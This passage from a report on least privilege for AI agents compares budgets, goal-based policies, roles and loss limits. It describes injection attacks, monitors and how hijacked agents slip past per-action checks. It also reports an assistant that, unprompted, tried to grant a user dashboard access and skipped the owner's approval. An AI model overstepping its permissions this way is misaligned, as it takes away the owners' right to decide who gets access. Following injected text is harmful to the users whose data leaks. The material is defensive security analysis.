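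The 147 units saved come from two good habits. If the assistant asked for both rights at the start but gave them back as soon as it finished, after 12 minutes, its total under the paper's formula would be 144 units. Giving the rights back early therefore saves 96 units, and asking for write access late saves the other 51.

The budget leaves the assistant free to adopt either habit. Starting from a full 600 units, the plan that uses more units would leave 460 after refills, which is plenty. An assistant that ignored unit use would still repair the build, so the plan that uses fewer units depends on the model choosing to save them.

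Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the proposal, and they say the simulation is not an empirical result. They leave open whether real agents would respond to the costs, and suggest that agents might ignore them or do the task less well to save budget.

In a companion study, Parkinson and colleagues tested part of this question, using the scenarios in which any of six tools can do the job. They added each tool's class and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description but enforced no restrictions. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B used a riskier tool before trying all the standard ones fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, the largest drop among the eight models. Adding irrelevant response times in the same format didn't reduce the rate for any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

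However, the costs mostly delayed the riskier choice. Qwen3.5-397B tried more of the standard tools and got the scripted error each time, but then often used a riskier tool. It completed 21.5% of scenarios without any riskier tool, compared with 18.8% when it saw no costs. The share rose to 51.1% when the researchers also told it to follow least privilege and to retry tools at the same level. Visible costs therefore seem useful mainly when the model is also told how to act on them. The study didn't test a budget that can run out, so the effect of the full proposal is still unknown.

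### When the agent's plan defines what it needs

An injected instruction to collect the user's private code can't change the task the user set, but it can change the agent's plan. The agent's next step is then to read a private repository, which requires read access. If the plan defines what the agent needs, the system should grant that access, then access to the next repository, and finally the right to publish. The attacker would get the private code even though each grant was the minimum for its step.

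A privilege can therefore be necessary for a step that should never happen. AgenTRIM's rule for exposing tools has this weakness, because an agent that proposes only a bank transfer gets exactly the tool it needs to make one. The protection has to come from the second model, which judges the call. Betser and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often without this model. It is partly independent of the agent because it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. But it reads a progress summary that draws on the outputs of earlier tools, which is where the injected text comes from.

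Causal gating handles this better, because the search program works out the path from the goal and the tool descriptions. An injected instruction can't add a step to that path unless it changes the goal or forges a fact. This works well if somebody can state the goal as a list of facts, such as "email sent" or "summary ready". That is much harder when the request is to keep several projects in good shape. If a language model translates the request into facts, the gate will enforce any mistake the model makes.

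Parkinson and colleagues treat the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile, and rely on limits that hold whatever the agent plans. In their simulated attack, the ceiling stops the agent from publishing the private code, but the agent still gets read access to eight private repositories, none of which it needs for its task of summarising public issues. The issuer grants the access because it fits within the envelope and the budget, without checking whether the task needs it. Under elastic least privilege, excess access therefore uses up budget and expires, but the scheme doesn't identify it as excess.

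A misled agent could also use the costs it is shown to find out which resources are sensitive. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing only broad bands of cost. They tried this on two small models in the companion study. Bands worked about as well as exact figures on one model and somewhat better on the other, though the samples were small.

To avoid the circularity, the definition must also require that the user's task call for the action, a condition much like the one in Wu and colleagues' test for skills. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly treats the model's output as an input to the authorization decision rather than the decision itself. The added condition brings back the question of what an unclear request covers. Dividing the work into steps can shorten how long an agent holds a privilege, but somebody still has to decide which steps belong to the task.

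### What stays in the context

An agent can retain what it learned through a privilege after losing that privilege. It could read private code at one step, give up its access, and publish the code from its context at the next, and each step would satisfy the per-step definition.

A per-task grant at least makes the dangerous combination visible, because both rights appear on one list. A system that checks only the current step would miss it. The sooner the agent gives up its rights, the less we can tell from its current rights about what it can disclose.

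Parkinson and colleagues respond with a rule that labels stay with the session after the agent gives up the rights. Sub-agents inherit the labels, and the agent can't escape them by asking for a new session, because the issuer opens a session only when an owner starts a task.

The labels also affect how many units permitted work counts for. After the assistant has read both public issues and private code, s stays at 3 for the rest of the session. Reading another repository's code then counts as 3 units a minute instead of 1.5, even if the assistant has returned every right above the baseline.

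This is a rough substitute for tracking where each piece of information goes. It treats a session that read one harmless line of a private file the same as one that read all the passwords. It also depends on the agent's context, memory and caches disappearing when the session ends. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and those notes could carry private text into a later session that lacks the label.

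The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository. A fresh session doesn't help if it has to read the same private code and untrusted text again. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner could grant exceptions, or that a trusted process could clean the material before it passes to a separate session. In both cases, somebody has to judge what is safe to release.

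### Approving requests at every step

Smaller grants lead to more requests. The biological curators' sessions with Claude Code averaged about 38 calls, so an agent that asked for permission before each call would interrupt its user that many times in an average session. Each request is also harder to judge than a request about the whole task, because a user who sees only one step may not know what the agent will do with the result.

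Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. If users approved harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, they would refuse only about one harmful request in 14. However, the 7% they refused might include most of the harmful requests. Parkinson and colleagues propose user studies that would compare individual prompts with grouped, explained requests and measure how often owners approve malicious requests.

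AgenTRIM has a model judge risky calls instead of prompting the user, but attackers may be able to mislead the judge as well as the agent. Causal gating needs no approval for low-risk steps, but it hides some risky tools until the user confirms something, so a task with many risky steps could still require many confirmations.

Under elastic least privilege, the issuer grants any request that is within the envelope and the agent's remaining budget without asking anyone. The build repair needs no approval. In the simulated attack, the agent asks for one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of the budget than the last, and the ninth exceeds what is left. The issuer then sends the owner one question and adds the next 21 requests to it, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a task to summarise issues. That is much easier to recognise as suspicious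 than 22 separate prompts. The issuer should also write the explanation from its own records, because an injected instruction may control the agent's account of why it needs the access.

If the owner doesn't answer within half an hour, the request lapses. The budget runs out before then, and the agent loses access to the eight repositories it had obtained. An attacker could use up the budget on purpose to stop legitimate work, which Parkinson and colleagues accept as a loss of availability but not of safety.

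The number of prompts is low only because the envelope is broad. In the example, the owner has agreed in advance that the assistant may read and write the contents of all 50 repositories, and that access was the main danger of the original token. A narrower envelope would have kept the attacker out of the private repositories, but the assistant would have had to wait for a policy change whenever a real task involved one of them.

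## Defining least privilege per goal

In an example from Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an employee named Emily asks her company's AI assistant for access to view a customer's usage dashboard. The assistant's task is to file an access request, which requires one privilege. Emily's goal is to see the dashboard before she reviews the customer's account tomorrow. The dashboard's owner could approve her request, an administrator could give her access directly, or a colleague could send her the figures. Unlike a task, which usually specifies something about the means, a goal specifies only the outcome.

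Under the per-goal definition of least privilege, an agent may use a privilege if doing so serves the purpose someone engaged the agent for. This definition seems to suit work like running an inbox, because a user who can't list the steps in advance may still be able to say what the work is for.

### Purpose-based access control and contextual integrity

Database researchers developed a similar idea to protect personal data. A company might be allowed to use its customers' email addresses for billing but not for marketing. Under purpose-based access control, the company labels its data with allowed and prohibited purposes, and the system compares these labels with the purpose of each query. Many designs arrange purposes in a tree, so that permission to use data for "administration" can also cover "billing". *Purpose-based access policy on provenance and data algebra* (2019) uses a graph instead,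 so a purpose can belong under several broader ones.

The comparison is simple, but it doesn't establish what anyone does with the data. An employee who enters "billing" and then copies the addresses into a marketing list would pass the check. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), one of the most serious problems is that systems usually treat a purpose as an identifier with no further meaning.

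Researchers have tried to define "purpose". *The Privacy Policy Permission Model* (2024) defines it as an ordered set of tasks, each of which requires exactly one item of data. This works for billing, but it reduces the goal to a list of steps. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a 2012 proposal that uses a mathematical model of planning to decide whether a sequence of actions fits a purpose. This approach doesn't fix the steps in advance, but several different plans may fit the same purpose.

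Under contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a flow of information is proper if it fits the social norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. For example, a patient can properly tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor can't properly tell the patient's employer, even if the employer could use the information to plan staff cover. Norms can therefore forbid access that would serve someone's goal.

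Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply contextual integrity to agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. When a user asks for a trip to Paris, a temporary agent makes the arrangements, and a filter gives it only the personal data the trip requires. But they adjust the filter's policy with a reward that balances privacy against task success. This is closer to a trade-off than to contextual integrity, since a large enough gain in task success might justify a data flow that the norms forbid.

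### Conseca

Whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains and on whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) uses this example to argue that a general-purpose agent needs a different policy for every purpose. The paper's system, Conseca, resembles systems that derive permissions from a task's text, but its policies are supposed to allow whatever is appropriate in the context, which may be more than the minimum the task requires.

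A language model writes the policy. It reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. It doesn't read the contents of emails or files, because an attacker might have written them. For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why. Ordinary software checks every proposed action against the policy and, if it refuses one, gives the agent the reason.

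In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send email only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. The last condition poorly captures what Alice wants, since it would block a reply with the subject "Server down".

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under one that banned all changes. They also planted an email telling its reader to forward every message about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent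 to perform the tasks in urgent emails and so had left the choice of actions to whoever wrote them.

These results are preliminary, since the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and the model is now old. The researchers name two limits that a better model wouldn't fully remove. The policy writer may misjudge what the user wants, and it can't predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it might approve a thousand emails because each is acceptable on its own. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy probably allows and assemble a harmful plan from actions that look harmless.

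### Whose purpose counts

Conseca and Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* both treat the user's request as trustworthy. Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, uses "intent" for the specific thing the user asked for, so its proposal is close to the per-task definition. For example, if the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting with the design team, the agent gets only the tool for creating calendar events.

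Auth0 concedes that the user might also have wanted the agent to check who is free, book a room and notify the team, and that nobody has solved how to tell which of these the user wanted. *From Scopes To Intent*, a talk by Hingnikar and Aguiar of Auth0, also calls inferring intent an unsolved problem.

Another weakness of Auth0's sample code is that it lets the agent call a tool if any of its current tasks permits it, even when the call is for a different task. If the agent were scheduling a meeting for one person and posting on Slack for another, it could also post on Slack as part of the scheduling. The system records a purpose for each permission but doesn't check that the agent uses the permission for that purpose.

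*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) derives an agent's purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, rather than from the user's request. The organisation's policies take precedence. A language model condenses these sources into a profile of the agent's mission, permitted work, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. The system judges the user's request against this profile, so an action the user wants can still be a violation.

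They tested this on 887 synthetic interactions with 35 invented agents. A language model sorted the interactions into four classes: legitimate use, innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, deliberate misuse, and attacks. Its average score across the classes, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 45% with the original policies and configuration and 79% with the profile. For innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, the score rose from 8% to 76%. The profile is based on the same documents, so the improvement apparently comes from stating the boundaries explicitly.

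Copty and colleagues also had a model check over 10,000 recorded agent runs for successful injections. Given one successful attack and one other run at random, this profile-based monitor would rank the attack as more suspicious about 95% of the time. The figure was 91% for AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. But at a fixed threshold, about 24% of the profile-based monitor's alarms were false, compared with 4% of AlignmentCheck's. The runs included no innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, so the only evidence on such requests comes from invented agents whose boundaries somebody had specified. That evidence doesn't show how well a model would judge a purpose like "office work".

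### When an access serves a goal

"Serves the goal" could mean that at least one successful plan includes the access, or that every successful plan does. The loose test permits the union of what all the plans use, while the strict test permits only what they have in common. Emily's goal shows how far apart these are:

| What the assistant might do | Could it help Emily see the figures? | Is it in every successful plan? |
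|---|---|---|
| Submit a request to the owner | Yes | No |
| Submit a request to a backup approver | Yes | No |
| Grant her access directly | Yes | No |
| Search colleagues' email for a copy | Yes | No |

The loose test permits all four, including two that most companies would forbid. It permits even more if the goal is broader. Emily wants to see the dashboard to prepare for the review, and presumably wants the review to go well so that the customer stays. Almost any document about the customer might help keep them. Emily hasn't said which of these goals the assistant should use.

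The strict test permits none of the four, because each has an alternative. A compromise would permit anything in at least one minimal plan. But a goal can have several minimal plans for the same reasons that an underspecified task has several minimal sets, and it probably has more because it leaves the means open. Strictness can also block harmless steps. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's tests, the agent sometimes tried to create an empty summary file before writing to it. The task didn't strictly require this, so the policy blocked it, and the agent couldn't find another way to continue.

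People usually use a test somewhere between the two. They ask whether an access is a reasonable way to pursue the goal, given what it exposes and what others expect. This is sensible, but it makes the goal only part of the test. For example, a manager would object to a direct grant, even if it helped Emily most, because the owner is supposed to approve access.

### The assistant that tried to grant access

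Vivek Vuppala, the product leader who wrote the article about Emily, describes an enterprise assistant that attempted the direct grant during a test. The assistant could file access requests. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

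This is a single anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't name the model or say how often it happened. But it is a hard case for the per-goal definition, because the assistant's action served the goal better than its assigned task did. The owner was away, so a request might not have succeeded in time. If nobody else could approve it and no copy of the figures existed, a direct grant would have been the only way to meet the deadline, and even the strict test would have permitted it. A tighter deadline can make more drastic actions necessary for a goal without giving the assistant any more right to take them.

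In Vuppala's solution, the assistant may submit one request for view-only access to one dashboard once Emily confirms the details. A separate service holds the right to change permissions and acts only after the designated approver agrees. The application refuses any attempt by the assistant to change permissions itself, so the solution doesn't depend on judging whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's reasoning led to the attempt. The assistant can still offer Emily a backup approver if company policy names one.

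Emily's goal is legitimate, but other people have a say in who sees the dashboard. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) therefore distinguishes permissions from an agent's alignment with its user's goals, and notes that permissions must sometimes work against those goals.

### Letting the goal only remove privileges

A more defensible version of the proposal uses the goal only to narrow a limit that somebody has set independently. Let L be the set of privileges within that limit, and let G be the set that the system judges to serve the current goal. The agent may use only L ∩ G, the privileges in both sets. Even if the system misjudges which privileges serve the goal, this set can't contain anything outside L. For example, if L lets the assistant submit requests but not grant access, the assistant may not grant access even to meet a deadline.

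*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves this property for a system in which whoever starts a session declares its purpose beforehand. The declaration includes a written objective and patterns that software can check for the permitted resources and actions, so someone has already translated the goal into privileges.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a model to turn the user's message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action and their bounds. Each tool call must satisfy both the certificate and the organisation's fixed policy, so a bad certificate can't permit anything that the policy forbids. But keeping the agent within the user's request also requires an accurate certificate and a correct estimate of each call's effects.

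In tests, three models identified the right kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests but the right resources for only 18% to 58%. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 drafts of actions that went beyond the request, many of them entries for larger amounts than the user had specified. It held these drafts for review, so it carried out none of them.

The system also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review, though 36 produced a usable draft. This result doesn't fairly measure how much narrowing hinders legitimate work, because 67 of the trials failed when the models made malformed calls, and Zhu and Wang didn't run the same trials without certificates. In a separate test with scripted actions and correct certificates, the system completed 44 of 102 legitimate tasks without review, the same number as the fixed policy alone. Narrowing may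 therefore do little to hinder legitimate work when the certificate is correct. Rescoring the model trials with stricter bounds eliminated all 40 excessive drafts but also reduced the number of usable drafts from 36 to 15.

Using the goal only to remove privileges loses much of the proposal's appeal. If the inbox agent finds an invoice and payments are outside L, it has to stop and ask, even if the user obviously wants the invoice paid. Somebody also has to choose L in advance. The company can do this for Emily's assistant because it knows what the assistant is for, but for a personal agent L may have to be as broad as any other fixed grant. Then the only guarantee is that the agent can't exceed its user's rights, and any further protection depends on judging the goal correctly.

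## Giving agents roles as employees have

A company that hires an accountant gives them the access its accountants usually have and expects them not to misuse it, without first listing every file they will need to open. Accountants, nurses and engineers are general-purpose workers too, because their employers can't predict all their tasks. Perhaps a company could likewise give an agent a position and the access rights that go with it.

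### Role-based access control

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches privileges to a role, such as nurse or bank teller, and assigns people to roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) describes a role as a set of transactions, each of which combines a program with the data it uses. A person can carry out a transaction only if they are currently using a role, they are authorized to take on that role, and the role allows the transaction.

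The permissions that come with a role don't depend on the current task. In a hospital, a doctor's role includes prescribing medicine, whatever the doctor is working on, while a pharmacist's role includes dispensing medicine but not prescribing it. A role can still be quite precise. For example, a bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need the same read and write access to the same savings file, but the teller's role allows only deposits and the supervisor's allows corrections.

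The main advantage of roles is low cost. An administrator adds new employees to an existing role and removes them when they leave. Ferraiolo and Kuhn consider roles the only logical choice for an organisation with high staff turnover. According to *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a NIST web page, the model became predominant because it makes security cheaper to administer.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn see roles as a way to apply least privilege, which they take to mean giving people only the privileges their jobs require. A job usually requires many more privileges than any one of its tasks. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, a 1995 NIST bulletin, says that people in a job category may get more privileges than they need because tailoring access is difficult. It treats this as a weakness of less precise systems and says roles would correct it, for instance by limiting each physician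 to the records of their own patients.

Large organisations didn't achieve that precision. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) describes research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth, who found that a business group of 3,000 people made 1,000 role changes in three months. Johnson estimated that 50% to 90% of employees in large organisations had more access than they should. Employers almost never took access away, so he could predict how long someone had worked at an organisation from how much access they had. Employers accepted this excess because they cared most about getting the work done.

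### Why a job description can't list every duty

Economists study a related problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why nobody writes one. People can't think of every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect that they or a court will know more later.

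Even a simple contract has gaps. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, presumably neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compare a robot with a worker, both rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears on the usual route, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The worker walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because the contract has implied terms that come from law and custom. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, and she may lose her job or her reputation, or feel guilty.

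A written rule against breaking vases wouldn't fully replace these terms. If the boxes contained medical equipment that patients urgently needed, most people wouldn't mind a broken vase, unless perhaps it was a sacred object. The worker can usually tell whether breaking the vase would be acceptable because she can predict what others would condemn.

The paper is about rewards, but its argument also applies to access rights. A nurse's role may let them open any record on the ward, but the nurse knows not to look up a neighbour out of curiosity. The hospital can tolerate the extra access because the role isn't the only limit on what the nurse does. An agent given the same role has the same rights but may lack the other limits.

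Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think outside penalties, such as damages or a refusal to hire someone again, "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They are more hopeful about an equivalent of guilt, in which a system gives negative weight to actions it predicts a community would condemn.

### Which restraints carry over to agents

**Selection.** Employers interview candidates, check references and can give newcomers less access at first. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, a trainee can have the supervisor's role with some transactions blocked. Selection could work better for agents, since a company can try the same AI model on thousands of test tasks before giving the agent any access. But good test results are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when an attacker has written the text it reads, and the provider may later change the model. Many agents also skip this stage. ITPro's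 *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, by a co-founder of the access-management vendor JumpCloud, describes agents that begin as software features or as experiments outside the IT department, and says their permissions often get less scrutiny than a new employee's.

New employees learn in training which uses of their access are acceptable. Language models have learned a lot about workplace norms from text. A current model would probably infer that it shouldn't break the vase, but following such norms reliably is harder. The assistant that tried to give Emily access to the dashboard skipped an approval step that most employees would have recognised.

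An employee who misuses access may lose their job or face a lawsuit. An agent has no wages or freedom to lose, so liability falls on people and companies instead. Someone accountable for an agent has a reason to restrict it, but the organisation has to decide who that is. Microsoft warned in July 2026 guidance that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, its user's, or a mixture, which makes it unclear who is accountable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody needs the authority to decide what happens. A named owner could have that authority for an agent.

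Employees protect their reputations because they want good references, but a single run of an agent has no career to protect. The model's provider does have a reputation, and it can retrain the model after complaints, which may improve every copy at once. But retraining comes too late for the first customers harmed, and the provider may never hear of a misuse that matters to only one company.

According to the National Academies' *Toward Better Usability, Security, and Privacy of Information Technology* (2010), real-world security depends mainly on deterrence rather than locks. A burglar could get through most front doors, but the risk of punishment makes it not worth doing. Johnson's proposed remedy for excess access, which Schneier supports, also relies on deterrence. Employees can extend their own access when they need to, but auditors check how they used it, and violators face penalties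 such as the "speeding tickets" Intel gave.

Penalties after the fact won't deter an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. But auditors may get a fuller record of an agent's work than of a person's. Silverlock proposes a log, kept outside the model, that records whether each action read, created, changed or deleted data, and for which task and person. An owner who finds misuse in the log can narrow the agent's access. This helps with small, repeated misuse but not with a single irreversible action.

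Roles designed for employees assume that people work at limited speed. *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, by Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax in Help Net Security, describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours, or nearly $14,000 an hour. Somebody ordering by hand would probably have attracted attention sooner. Silverlock warns that an agent can copy a database table to an outside address before controls designed for human speed react.

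But human slowness was already a weak protection for large databases, because people with computers can also do a lot of damage quickly. Schneier recalls that in 2007 a British tax official had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records. The official found it easier to copy the whole database of 25 million people onto disks, which then got lost in the post.

An employee can do only so much at once, and colleagues can usually tell who did a piece of work. One agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and may start another agent to do part of the work, as Michael Scott, chief information security officer of the data-access vendor Immuta, points out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. The person who made the original request may not know which systems these agents used.

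Roles also often rely on different people checking one another. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the common rule that nobody should both initiate and authorise the same payment. A company could formally satisfy this rule by having one copy of a model initiate payments and another copy authorise them, but hidden text in a single invoice might mislead both copies.

### Whose rights the agent should have

Because many of these restraints are weaker for agents, an employee's role may be tolerable for the employee but unsafe for an agent. An agent gets exactly that role under the simplest arrangement, where it uses its user's login. Thakker rules this out because the agent inherits everything the user can reach, and its actions look the same as the user's in the logs. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, likewise said, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles,"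 at an October event reported by MeriTalk (2026).

Thakker would always give an agent its own identity. An agent that does a job for the business gets permissions for that job. For example, an agent that sorts support tickets could read the whole queue but change only labels and routing. If the agent works for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Silverlock's system applies the same limit and also restricts the agent to the privileges in the task's template.

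The intersection is a sensible limit because neither the user nor the agent can use the other's extra rights. But if A covers everything an office assistant might do, A ∩ U may still include nearly all of the user's rights. The ticket-sorting agent has no single user, so its limit is A alone, and somebody still has to work out what belongs in A.

Scott argues that agents should be lower-trust identities, which don't automatically get all the access of the people they work for, because an agent may do its task in a way nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. This is a good reason to give an agent less access than a person, but it doesn't determine how much less. An agent that checks the payroll for errors has to read salaries, however little the company trusts it. Scott would ask whether the agent needs particular data for its task, which still means deciding access task by task.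 He says the people responsible for the data often know what the agent needs better than the security team does.

How much access an agent should have also depends on supervision. At the event MeriTalk covered, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cuts, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. If Rojas is right about staffing, agencies can't use human review to justify broad roles.

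### Roles for tasks instead of positions

Microsoft recommends that every agent have its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose, as an employee might. But it recommends building the agent's roles around discrete tasks, "not teams or org charts". Its examples include "Create a draft ticket" and "Summarize labeled documents". The agent's identity stays the same, while extra rights last only as long as a particular piece of work.

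This is partly a response to the way agents' roles expand. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a general "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants a broader role than intended and never revisits the decision. Several narrow roles can also be dangerous together. An agent with access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system, but it can combine what it learns from all of them.

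A role called "Create a draft ticket" is a reusable set of permissions for a type of task. It is narrower than a position and easier to justify, but it loses some of the administrative savings that made roles attractive, because somebody has to define a role for each type of work and decide which roles an agent needs for a request like "run my inbox".

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that companies used roles as a compromise, to avoid changing people's access for every task, and that this compromise is "no longer forced" because software can choose an agent's permissions in milliseconds. The paper suggests that an agent is easier to govern than an employee in this respect. In its tests, predicting each task's permissions removed 78% of the risk-weighted access that department roles had left in place.

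The argument is persuasive about the effort needed to change access. But Schneier also says employees get excess access because it is often unclear what information they need until they need it. Faster software doesn't remove this difficulty, and the paper's task classifier sometimes withheld needed permissions.

Roles may still be useful as an outer limit. If a malicious task description caused the classifier to grant too much, the role would limit the excess. The same tests didn't measure this benefit, because none of the tasks came from an attacker. Adding the department roles to the classifier removed only two more permissions across the 100 tasks, and the tasks needed both.

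### How organisations assign access in practice

Much of the recent evidence comes from companies that sell access controls. According to ITPro, a JumpCloud survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US found that non-human identities outnumbered employees in 83% of organisations, and only 21% had controls to govern them. A quarter required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Non-human identities usually include ordinary service accounts as well as agents, so the first two figures are weak evidence about agents specifically. The fall in human review is more relevant, though it depends on what each respondent considered high-risk.

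The article also describes how agents get broad access. A team gives a trial agent an existing account or key, the trial becomes a permanent service, and the agent keeps its original access. An agent may also inherit the permissions of the person who created it and stay active after that person changes jobs. The article gives no figures on how often this happens, but Microsoft and Scott, who also have products to sell, describe similar problems.

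Employees' access isn't well controlled either. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* reports a survey by another vendor, CloudEagle, in which half of enterprise staff had excessive privileges and 48% of former staff still had working credentials months after leaving. The first figure is at the bottom of Johnson's 2009 range, although the two probably measure different things. A company that copies an employee's role for an agent may therefore also copy excess privileges accumulated over years.

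### "Needed" or "customary for the position"

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's procedure for least privilege is to identify the user's job, determine the minimum set of privileges for it, and restrict the user to that set. For a general-purpose job, the minimum set is still very broad.

In practice, Ferraiolo and Kuhn say, the policies behind a role come from "existing laws, ethics, regulations, or generally accepted practices". A pharmacist's role excludes prescribing, even when a patient lacks only a prescription to get their medicine, because law and custom leave that decision to a doctor. The role therefore sets a worker's permissions by what is customary for their position rather than by what they need.

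This is often a better question because it has an answer before the work starts, and that answer accounts for other people's interests, such as the dashboard owner's right to decide who sees it. When several minimal sets of permissions would work, custom can also determine which one to grant. If a company's support staff always contact customers through the ticket system, an agent in that position doesn't need email, although email would work equally well.

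But the permissions a role customarily carries aren't the fewest a task needs, and they may not even include all the ones it needs. In the fictional company used to test the task classifier, the department roles were far broader than most tasks required, yet five of the 600 tasks still needed a permission their department's role lacked.

Custom is also a poorer guide for agents than for people. The customary permissions of a nurse or an accountant developed over decades, among workers who could lose their jobs and could open only so many files in a day. An agent's position may be a few months old, so a company has little to copy except the role of the employee the agent assists. Experience could soon produce a sensible customary role for an agent that sorts support tickets, because the work repeats, but a personal agent that does different work for every user may never have such a role.

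## Bounding consequences instead of minimising privileges

Bounding consequences means limiting how much harm an agent's actions can do, without first working out which rights it strictly needs. For example, a shop owner who lets an agent handle refunds can't predict which customers will ask for one, but can probably say how much the shop can afford to lose in a day. The owner could use that amount as the limit on what the agent can cost the shop.

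Both questions are meant to limit damage. Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for least privilege in 1975 was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, and Li and colleagues recommend it for agents like OpenClaw partly because a mistaken plan can then do less harm. Least privilege limits the damage indirectly, by removing rights, whereas the shop's owner would limit it directly.

### The two optimisation problems

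Let S be a privilege set, and let w(S) be its size, or its total weight if the owner has given each privilege a weight. Least privilege then poses this problem:

minimise w(S), subject to S being sufficient for the job.

For bounded consequences, let d be a design, meaning a privilege set together with any other limits on the agent, such as a spending cap. Let V(d) be how useful the agent is under that design, let L(d) be the greatest loss it could cause whatever it does, and let B be the greatest loss the owner will accept. The problem becomes:

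maximise V(d), subject to L(d) ≤ B.

The first problem's constraint includes the job's needs, so an owner who misjudges them grants too much or too little. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that nobody can know an agent's least-privilege policy until somebody specifies the task. The second constraint doesn't include the job's needs, so an owner can check whether L(d) exceeds B before knowing the task. To compare designs, the owner still needs a rough idea of what makes the agent useful, but a mistake there makes the agent less useful without making it more dangerous.

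The two problems can have very different solutions. An agent that runs the payroll must be able to transfer a month's wages, so a solution to the first problem includes that right however much money is at stake. A solution to the second would exclude it unless the owner added a limit, such as allowing payments only to accounts on the staff list. But a solution to the second can include a right that the agent never needs, as long as the right is harmless.

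An owner who bounds consequences doesn't have to list the agent's needs but does have to measure loss. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers two related concepts. An agent's "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible after security controls take effect. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Both help an owner compare designs, but neither has a unit of measurement.

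### Fifty dollars a refund

Suppose the shop's payment service lets the agent make up to 40 refunds a day, each of up to $50. The shop can then lose at most $50 × 40 = $2,000 a day through refunds, whether the agent misreads the refund policy or follows instructions that a customer hid in a complaint.

Neither limit would be enough alone. With only the $50 cap, the agent could make thousands of refunds, and with only the limit of 40 refunds a day, a single refund could empty the account. The total loss also depends on how soon somebody notices, and could reach $14,000 in a week or $730,000 in a year.

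The payment service has to enforce the limits, because an instruction to stay within a budget is only as reliable as the model that reads it. Even an honest agent may plan badly. *BAGEN* (2026), which studies whether agents can predict their own costs, reports that their estimates are systematically optimistic.

Suppose the shop belongs to a chain that runs 100 such agents on the same model with the same instructions. If a complaint can mislead one agent, similar complaints can probably mislead them all. The possible loss is then $200,000 a day, even though every agent stays within its own limits.

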